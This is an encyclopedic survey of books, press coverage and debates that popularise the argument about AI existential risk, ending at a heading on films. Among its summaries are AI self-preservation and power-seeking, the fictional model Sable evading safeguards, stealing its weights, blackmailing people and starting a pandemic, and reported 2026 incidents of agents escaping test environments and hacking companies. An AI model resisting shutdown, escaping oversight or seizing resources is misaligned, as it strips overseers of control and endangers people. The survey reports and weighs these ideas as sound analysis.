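# Popular media on AI risk: books, films, videos, podcasts and online communities

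## The argument being popularised and how its spread can be studied

Popular media on AI risk are the books, films, online videos, podcasts, newsletters and social media posts through which a general audience learns that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause very large harm, up to human extinction. Few people learn of this idea from research papers. The popular versions usually shorten an argument that philosophers and computer scientists developed over about twenty years.

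Much of the discussion concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The AI safety field consists of the researchers, policy staff and organisations trying to reduce AI risk. A large part of its technical work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

### The core argument

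Most popular versions rest on four claims:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability in practically every field.
2. A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
3. Almost any goal gives such a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Present training methods do not reliably set a system's goals.

If all four hold, developers could build a system that pursues something they never intended and resists their attempts to stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The term also covers people passively handing over control, which dramatic retellings tend to leave out.

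A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the word in this sense in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was clever in only one narrow domain. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, gives two reasons to expect AI to surpass humans. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human player. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the precedent is stronger for tasks that a computer can score than for tasks like diplomacy.

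The claim about goals comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), where Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have any degree of that skill and use it to count grains of sand. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, not which goals developers are likely to produce.

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the illustration that nearly every popular account repeats. Programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. The machine has no malice toward people, and paperclips stand in for any goal that leaves out human welfare. Yet Bostrom ends the paper by recommending that superintelligence be developed, with great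 care, as soon as possible, because it could help avert other existential risks.

An AI system whose goal is to make paperclips would have reason to resist being switched off or reprogrammed to make staples, because either would stop it making paperclips. The same reasoning applies to curing diseases or proving theorems, so very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones: staying in operation, keeping the same goals, and acquiring resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to drivers who have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel.

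The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power may help an agent reach its goals without the agent pursuing it, because agents have several goals and weigh them against each other. Money would serve many of his own aims, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also argues that a catastrophe would require a wide range of systems to pursue power so far that they accepted the disempowerment of all humanity. MIRI's best example on the other side is Stockfish, the top chess program, which never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy. MIRI expects similar tenacity from any system able to finish long and difficult projects. But a chess program has no other values that could restrain it, and whether a superintelligence would have any depends on how training works.

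Developers of modern AI design a learning algorithm, run it on data and feedback, and obtain a network whose workings they can only partly understand. They do not write its goals into it line by line, so MIRI describes it as "grown". MIRI compares this process to evolution, which favoured whatever spread genes but produced an animal that likes sugar and fat and invents junk food. Small experiments show a similar mismatch between what training rewards and what a system comes to pursue. In one that Thorstad describes, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found reward-seeking, roughly behaviour aimed at whatever earns a high score in training, in frontier models, with an upward trend across one company's production training run. This supports the claim that training can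 produce goals developers did not intend, but it does not by itself show that such models would seek power.

Thorstad answers that the worst examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right moral reasons. MIRI had already written that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. So the two sides can disagree about what the same transcript shows, and a better transcript would not settle the disagreement.

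Direct evidence is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October 2026 review, describes the findings in current systems as weak but says they do not refute the theory, since the behaviour may appear only at capability levels that nobody has yet tested. That is logically fair, but it makes the argument hard to check. It also puts governments in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Popular writers face a similar difficulty. They have mostly had to ask audiences to follow a chain of reasoning, which may be why so many use the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips.

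### The main rival views

Some critics think present harms matter more. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) regards doomsday coverage as a distraction from the collapse of public-interest regulation. Other critics think that companies and reporters exaggerate what AI can do, and that a machine beyond human control is therefore mere speculation. Still others, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, accept that AI brings dangers but expect gradual development and countermeasures to keep them manageable.

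Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested some of these positions by writing them out as premises and conclusions. They found little evidence that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms. Politicians kept passing laws on deepfakes, for example. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.) They also dispute the view that people could intervene in time by withholding resources or switching the system off, because a superintelligence could probably get around any barrier people put up after building it. People would then have to intervene when deciding whether to build one, a decision on which the optimists and the alarmed agree more than their tone suggests. The view that capabilities are exaggerated became harder to defend in 2026, when OpenAI's systems produced a breakthrough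 on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones, and compared them in pairs. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, while 19 per cent concerned present facts, half the share expected from the mix of premises. Values mattered even less; LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. One show's guests are a narrow sample, but the pattern suggests that listeners choosing between the two sides have to judge competing accounts of how things will unfold, and that looking up facts will resolve little of the disagreement.

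### How the argument reached the public

In the 2000s the argument circulated on blogs and forums. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a first-hand account, reports that about twenty people in California's South Bay were worried about AI risk in 2009, with many more commenting on the relevant blogs. The rationalist community, as it is now called, grew around one forum, LessWrong, and its members first popularised many of the arguments. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time, later became a large source of money and staff for AI safety.

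Several famous people warned publicly about AI in 2014. That spring the physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, were among those who signed a newspaper article prompted by the film *Transcendence*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later and became a bestseller, and in October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Most AI researchers were unmoved. *Diary of a Doomer* is a researcher's memoir whose title reclaims a usually hostile word for people who think AI catastrophe is likely. It recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, all played down the danger. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2016 the mockery had given way to polite lack of interest.

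OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which let millions of people try a capable system for themselves. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, Hinton and Bengio, who had changed their minds, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, *TIME* ran the cover line "THE END OF HUMANITY", which Techdirt's *2023* treats as the high point of a headline contest. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit that November.

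In September 2026, a researcher posted a resignation thread on X, one post of which drew 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills* (Gilmour, 2026) described the reaction as unusually broad, with liberal and conservative pundits, politicians and investors all joining in. Within days of the thread, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development.

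Others had given much the same warning for years, and two articles try to explain why this one spread. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes a colleague's explanation that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete case, and that anxiety about jobs and data centres was already high. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that the public had become more receptive since earlier warnings, and adds that fear sells. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses made in the week the warning spread.

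Lazar and colleagues called 2023 the year extinction risk "went mainstream", and *Diary of a Doomer* describes people hoping for this around 2016. People keep announcing that the topic has gone mainstream, partly because "mainstream" can mean several different things.

### From reach to action

Suppose a ten-minute video about the paperclip example has a million views. That figure measures its reach, and overstates it if some people watched twice. Attention is how long viewers watched. If the average view lasted ninety seconds, people watched for a total of 1.5 million minutes out of a possible ten million, and much of the audience probably left before learning why the machine would resist shutdown.

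Someone can also watch to the end and still misunderstand the argument, concluding that robots might turn evil. Even specialists often do not know the argument well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 63 per cent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The paper's summary says only 21 per cent had heard of it, which does not match its own table.) Only a tenth of the people Field approached replied, so the figure is rough.

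A video persuades viewers if they come to believe something they would not have believed without it. People who click on a video about AI catastrophe may already be worried, so even a million views may not have changed anyone's mind. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites evidence that media coverage affects which issues people consider important, and that attitudes to new technology can "mirror the news media's stance". But attitudes could also match coverage because editors follow their readers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, notes that little work has examined whether people update their beliefs after hearing structured arguments.

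Action means donating, writing to a legislator or changing careers. Persuasion does not always lead to action, and people can act without being persuaded. For example, a viewer who already agreed with a video may learn from it where to apply for a job.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The works themselves | Which arguments does a book, film or video present? | Whether the audience took them in |
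| Audience counts | How many people did a work reach, and for how long? | What they understood or came to believe |
| Records of online conversation | Who discusses AI risk, and which posts spread? | The views of people who read and never post |
| Comparison with sources | Does the popular version match the research behind it? | Whether the errors misled anyone |
| Experiments and polls | Do opinions change after exposure, or over time? | For experiments, whether the change lasts; for polls, what caused it |
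| Surveys of people who entered the field | Which works do they credit? | How many others saw the same works and did nothing |
| Grant and spending records | Who paid, how much and for what? | Whether the money changed what anyone said |

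## Popular books: what they argue and how they were received

A book can present the whole argument, including steps that a ten-minute video leaves out. Since 2014, more than a dozen books for general readers have tried to explain AI risk or dismiss it. Before ChatGPT, authors had to ask readers to imagine a capable machine, but later authors could assume that readers had used one, and most of them wrote with more urgency.

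### 2014 to 2020

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a work of academic philosophy that reached an unexpectedly large audience. The Center for AI Safety, in *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, credits it with launching modern concern about AI safety. Bostrom had already published the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and his main additions concern speed and control. He argues that if a machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the project that built it could gain a large enough lead to dominate the world. Developers could try to control such a machine by shaping its goals or by limiting what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Bostrom finds problems with both. A confined machine could behave well while weak and stop once strong, which he calls a treacherous turn. Shaping its goals could fail because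 the machine might meet them in harmful ways, such as paralysing people's faces into permanent grins when told to make them smile.

He writes for a patient reader who does not mind tables and newly coined terms, and he warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong. The book reached seventeenth place on *The New York Times*'s list of science bestsellers in August 2014. That list covered only science books, so the ranking is weaker evidence of a mass readership than a place on the main nonfiction list would be.

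Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for a wider readership and in a more optimistic tone. He opens with a story in which a secretive team builds an AI called Prometheus. It first earns money from online piecework, then moves into film production, and eventually gives the team control of the world. People are still in charge at the end, so the story is as much about who owns the AI as about the AI itself. Later he describes a dozen possible futures, including a benevolent AI dictator, an AI that keeps humans like zoo animals, and a society that gives up advanced technology. Tegmark wants readers to decide what a good outcome would be, while Bostrom spends most of his book on what could go wrong. *Life 3.0* also became a *New York Times* bestseller.

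Russell built *Human Compatible* (2019) around a technical proposal. AI researchers have usually designed machines to pursue a fixed objective that people supply. Russell thinks this is the basic mistake, because nobody can write down everything they care about and a capable machine will achieve exactly what they wrote. He compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell would instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

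He shows with a small calculation why such a machine would let people switch it off. A robot is considering whether to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the average result is +10. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. But it can also propose the booking and leave Harriet free to switch it off. There is a 60 per cent chance that she likes the plan, in which case it is worth +30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance that she stops it, which gives 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, more than either alternative. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan and E means the average over what the robot believes,

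E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

so a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good gains by deferring. The calculation assumes that Harriet judges correctly what is good for her. The gain also shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain, so a machine that was confident and wrong would have no reason to wait.

Russell addresses other AI researchers as much as the public, and he does not ask them to stop their work. expanding.mind's *Human Compatible*, an outline of his book of the same name, reports that he considers a ban "futile" because the economic and strategic incentives to continue are too strong.

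Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a work of journalism that describes failures that were already harming people, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, alongside odd laboratory results, such as a boat-racing program that drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Christian argues that in both cases engineers trained a system on a stand-in for what they wanted. The book gave readers who cared about fairness but had no interest in extinction a way into the subject. It also makes the future risk look like a larger version of a familiar engineering problem, an assumption that writers on opposing sides dispute.

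In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats AI as one of several threats to humanity's long-term future. His tone is moral and sober. He estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, compared with about one in a hundred for the twentieth century. He assigns AI a one in ten chance, more than any other single danger, and engineered pandemics one in thirty. Ord uses the fossil record to put an upper limit of about 0.05 per cent a century on the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. No such record exists for AI, and his one in ten is a personal judgement. Readers could still use it to compare AI with other risks, which few earlier popular accounts made possible.

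All five authors wanted people to go on developing AI, with more care and more research.

### After ChatGPT

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, let a language model write part of the prologue to *The Coming Wave* (2023). The passage demonstrated how capable AI had become, but the book is mainly about the spread of powerful tools. Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology to become cheap and available to almost anyone. This could lead to catastrophe, and the surveillance needed to prevent it could create a police state. He calls the challenge of avoiding both outcomes the containment problem and addresses it mainly to governments and business leaders. He considers debate about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, a distraction from what merely competent AI will soon do.

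*Nexus* (2024), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, turns to AI after a long history of how myths, bureaucracies and printing held societies together. Harari argues that earlier information technologies passed on what people decided, while AI can make decisions and invent ideas itself. He retells the paperclip story, but his more telling example is Facebook, whose algorithms promoted hatred in Myanmar while optimizing for user engagement. Both *Nexus* and *The Coming Wave* were bestsellers, and both present AI risk mainly as a political problem, with much less about a single machine taking over.

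Sceptics used the same chatbots as evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reserve their harshest criticism for software marketed as able to predict individuals' futures, such as who will commit a crime. In their one chapter on extinction, they argue that AI becomes more general in steps and that societies should strengthen their defences against particular threats such as cyberattacks. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more dismissive in *The AI Con* (2025), where they treat promises of utopia and warnings of doom as two forms of the same sales pitch. Their view depends on present systems being much less capable than advertised, which has become less plausible since the book appeared. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a reported history of OpenAI and another bestseller, relies much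 less on that assumption. Hao documents the company's harm to data workers in Kenya and communities near data centres in Chile, and describes fear of rogue AI as a belief that helped OpenAI's founders justify concentrating power in their own hands.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the bluntest book published on AI risk. Yudkowsky founded MIRI and Soares is its president. The book is 272 pages long, which is short for the scope of its argument. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in *The New York Times*, describes it as a mass-market version of the case Yudkowsky had been making in Silicon Valley for two decades.

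The first six chapters contain the main argument. In chapter 1 Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer events, and argue that humans are nowhere near the upper limit. In chapter 2 they describe AI as "grown, not crafted". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that they compare the billions of numbers that training produces, called weights, to a baby's DNA. Parents know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour.

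In chapter 3, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training tends to produce AI systems that want things, because it rewards success at difficult tasks and systems that persistently steer toward an outcome succeed more often. They use "want" to describe behavior rather than a feeling. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, sets traps and uses every opening it gets. In chapter 4 they add that what a system ends up wanting may have little to do with what its trainers rewarded, which they illustrate with human evolution and junk food.

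In chapter 5 they ask why such a system would not leave people alone. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, lists the five hopes they try to rule out: that the system would find people useful, trade with them, want some altered kind of human, keep them as pets, or not care enough to kill them. Their general answer is that a future full of flourishing people is a very particular arrangement of matter, and a system with unrelated goals would have no more reason to bring it about than people have to make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. Chapter 6 is about the fight between people and such a system, which they compare to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army.

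The next three chapters tell a fictional story in which the AI company Galvanic has trained a model called Sable, which begins thinking in a language its developers cannot interpret. Sable gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody is watching. Linß (2026), in the German review *Maschine gegen Mensch*, highlights that it pays for more chips by stealing cryptocurrency and blackmailing people with stolen data. Sable then gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic that lasts for years. It later improves itself into a superintelligence, builds microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth in power plants and sends probes into space. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible course of events and do not claim to know what would really happen. They think people can be confident of losing to a much stronger player without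 being able to predict its moves.

The last five chapters concern the response. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to correct: space probes, which engineers cannot repair after launch; nuclear reactors, which can go out of control faster than operators respond; and computer security, which has to hold against an intelligent attacker. They argue that superintelligence presents all three difficulties together and that humanity gets only one real attempt. They compare today's AI developers to alchemists, complain that experts soften what they say in public, and then set out their demand.

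Yudkowsky and Soares demand a worldwide halt to any research that could lead to superintelligence. Under their proposal, governments would agree by treaty to shut down such research and monitor most high-performance AI chips. It would be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Training runs for leading models in 2025 used tens of thousands. The signatories would use force if necessary to uphold the treaty, including against countries that had not signed. Yudkowsky and Soares are open to an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

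Collier writes that mainstream safety organisations see this as abandoning useful work for a policy that nobody could implement and that would wreck the world economy if somebody did. Steven Levy, reviewing the book for *Wired*, found its proposed remedies even less likely than the extinction it predicts. But a treaty with poor prospects may still be the best option if the first eleven chapters are right about the danger, though even an easy treaty would be a mistake if they are wrong.

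### What the sales figures show

The book came out on 16 September 2025. It was number seven on the New York Times bestseller list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*.

Supporters had campaigned to get the book onto the bestseller lists. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity recommended the book to effective altruists months before publication. On publication day, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) told readers that pre-orders and first-week sales count together toward the lists, and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas gifts. Publishers and authors often run such campaigns, and the purchases were real. But a bestseller list compares sales within a single week, so a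 few thousand committed supporters buying at once can lift a book above one that sells more over a year. At one point in the campaign, pre-orders had reached about 5,000, and a supporter estimated that another 20,000 would take the book to number one. A chatbot's forecast of 8,000 to 15,000 first-week sales also circulated.

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that the costs of producing and promoting the book had far exceeded any income. The authors had predicted that they would probably never "see a dime". The loss is weak evidence of how many copies sold, because the costs included a large publicity campaign. But it suggests that profit was an unlikely motive for writing the book, which is relevant to the common charge that people talk about AI doom to make money.

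Demand lasted long enough to interest foreign publishers. 4o4 AI's *MIRI Newsletter #125* lists editions in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian, with Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions due in spring 2026. Reviewers had a German edition that September, and Vintage scheduled a British paperback of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) for the same month.

None of this measures how many buyers read the book. Some copies were gifts, and others went to people who had followed Yudkowsky for years and already agreed with him. By early 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from 78 readers on Apple Books. That is far more favorable than the professional reviews, probably because people who rate a book have usually chosen it, while critics read what an editor assigns them.

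Evidence about changed minds is weaker still. Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that the aim was to get public figures discussing the danger openly, so that other people could stop discussing it "in hushed tones". MIRI reported in its appeal that rogue superintelligence had become a routine part of mainstream coverage and that several members of Congress credited the book with influencing their thinking. These claims come from an organisation that was raising money, and they concern conversations with people who had agreed to meet it. One legislator, Representative Brad Sherman, did act in public by holding up a copy in Congress in January 2026, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

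Others saw no such change. The podcast page *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in 2026, introduces Soares as still worried about something everyone else had dropped. A few months of attention to a bestseller fit both accounts. The much larger surge in attention came in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and a researcher's resignation thread had spread. By then the book had been on sale for a year. It may have prepared some of the people who responded, but sales figures cannot show that.

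### How reviewers divided

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was enjoyable and whether its argument was right. Ian Leslie found it "a lot of fun" in *The Observer*, while a review in *Transformer*, a newsletter about AI, said it should be a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". *Booklist* gave it a starred review. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicts. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere and "just wrong", and Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called the argument compelling but fatally flawed. In *The Times Literary Supplement*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the situation was worrying, but much less so than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

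Stephen Marche's review in *The New York Times*, which also covered *The AI Con*, compared *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a Scientology manual. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Scene Wiki's entry on the book, found something useful in every review except this one. Marche accused Yudkowsky and Soares of never defining superintelligence, which they do on page 4. Alexander is sympathetic to the book, but readers can easily check the page reference.

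Much of the harshest criticism came from people who share the worry about AI risk. Collier says in her review that she does, and considers the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* is subtitled "The cause of AI safety deserves better than this". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the book lacks the clear account its reviewer had hoped for of how modern AI works and why experts fear it. These reviewers already knew the arguments and were judging how well the book made them, while newcomers might care more about whether they could follow it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* tries to judge the book by each standard separately. It rejects the book's thesis and recommends skipping the final part, but calls the first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience.

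The title attracted attention but also put some people off. Jeremy Williams, an environmental writer who had read widely on AI during 2026 but had not planned to read this book, calls the title hyperbolic in *Book review* (Williams, 2026). MIRI insists that it is meant literally. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that this puts reviewers in an odd position, because the only question that matters about a claim that everyone will die is whether it is correct. Many reviews spent at least as long on the authors' personalities as on that question. Counting favourable and hostile reviews would therefore be a poor way to judge the argument, and it would not show what ordinary readers thought of it either.

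### Objections and the authors' replies

The deepest dispute is over whether AI will improve gradually. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps from below human ability to far above it, yet she points out that they give the idea only two sentences in their introduction. If AI improves gradually, she argues, developers get many attempts, because they can study each generation, fix what goes wrong and use what they learn on the next. Yudkowsky has answered that his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. In the version of his reply that Kraus describes, an AI that developers can test safely is by definition too weak to kill them, and at some point they have to trust their methods on one that is strong enough, much like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

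This reply is better than Collier allows, because even a gradual rise in capability passes the point at which failure becomes fatal. But crossing that point matters less if the system just above it closely resembles the one just below, and Kraus is right that Yudkowsky and Soares never show why the two should differ so much. Engineers send spacecraft to Mars after testing them on Earth, and some of them work. The two sides really disagree about how often this approach would work for AI, and "everyone dies" requires that it almost never would.

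Kraus thinks near-future AI systems might be clever enough to help with alignment research and still safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system able to solve alignment on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones. They accept that AI can help researchers look inside models, but say that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. Their answer is stronger against plans to hand the whole problem to AI than against plans to use many limited systems on pieces of the work that people can check.

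Collier also objects that the case has not changed since 2008, although AI has. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, had little faith in neural networks, and concluded that superintelligence would have alien goals. Developers now grow AI from human writing, yet he draws the same conclusion and cites this process as a reason for it. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the type of AI was never essential to the argument. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even for a machine whose parts people fully understood, so a machine they do not understand only makes things worse. This reply is consistent, but another commenter noticed that Sabien was defending the claim that superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, whereas the book claims it would kill everyone. The book's narrower claim depends on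 details about how real systems behave, which the change from handwritten code to training on human text could affect a great deal.

The Changing Lanes review disputes an earlier step, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want anything. When the newsletter reposted the review, it added some evidence against this position from an Anthropic experiment. Models graded transcripts after being told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for whoever had written them, and they gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time. When they were told that a positive grade would lead to punishment instead, the figure fell to 3 per cent. The models seem to have tried to spare the writer in both cases, which is close to what the book means by wanting, though that goal is hardly alien to humans.

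Even an AI that wanted something harmful might lose. Kraus lists places where Sable's plan could fail: developers could take its private language as a warning, companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system wrote. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. This brings the dispute back to alignment, because the defending AIs would have to be at least partly trustworthy.

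Kraus finds the human characters in the Sable story harder to believe than the machine. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. The events of summer 2026 partly tested this objection. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, agents inside OpenAI began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July, and OpenAI made only an incomplete admission at the end of that month. The delay supports the authors' low opinion of how companies behave. But investigators did identify the agents, and public alarm followed within weeks, which Kraus had predicted and the story leaves out.

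Other critics say the book's argument cannot be tested. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces this criticism from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and whose critics say it will help destroy the world. Mechanize does accept the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. Sabien answers that MIRI's predictions about deception, hacking and unintended drives are already coming true. Such behavior fits the book's theory, but it also fits milder theories in which developers find these faults and correct most of them.

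The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but says that even "a serial doom-monger" may turn out to be right. A failed forecast is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, including his remark to the journalist Kevin Roose that AI had a 99.5 per cent chance of killing him, but it does not show which step of the book's argument is false.

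El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tries to find one. El Louadi, who teaches management in Tunis, argues that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed an intelligence explosion, nobody has seen AI improve itself in a sustained way or act with strategic awareness. He adds that progress has followed smooth trends and cost more each year, and that talk of extinction distracts people from the concentration of power in a few companies. His evidence ends in November 2025, and his claim that systems show no autonomous agency is out of date after the behaviour of OpenAI's agents the following summer. He is on firmer ground when he notes that Yudkowsky and Soares take a familiar chain of reasoning and present its conclusion as inevitable, where other writers had given it a probability.

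### The books of 2026

Authors who published in 2026 wrote for readers who had already heard the warning, and they focused on the people and companies involved. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* treats AI as an attempt by very rich men to replace workers. Lovely refuses to choose between worrying about present harms and worrying about extinction. The book carries praise from the left-wing magazine *Jacobin* and from an editor at *Compact*, which has many conservative readers. Its subtitle promises to explain how to stop the "trillion-dollar race", so Lovely joins Yudkowsky and Soares in opposing the race, but gives readers a reason that doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence.

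That autumn Roose, whose reporting had made Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent famous, published *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the feuds among the people racing to build human-level AI. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) presents it as a reminder that billionaire executives had fought over the danger for a decade or more before the public took notice. The book was well timed, and Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds driving the AI race* (2026) introduced it in October by observing that the world seemed to be waking up to warnings about rogue AI. In an interview with CBS News, *Kevin Roose on AI*, Roose applied a human diagnosis to the machines themselves, which could now talk, calling them "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". Twelve years earlier, Bostrom had worked hard to stop readers from imagining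 AI as a human villain.

That same October, Penguin Random House was taking pre-orders for *Smarter Than Us*, by Hinton and Barss. In it, Hinton explains why the machines he helped create may soon surpass people and what we can still do about it.

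## Films, television, games and web fiction about dangerous AI

Yudkowsky and Soares added Sable to a long list of fictional machines that turn on people. Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than read a book about alignment. But a film usually needs a villain and a fight that the heroes might win, and the researchers' argument includes neither. The most useful way to compare these stories is to ask why the machine harms people.

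### Why the machines do harm

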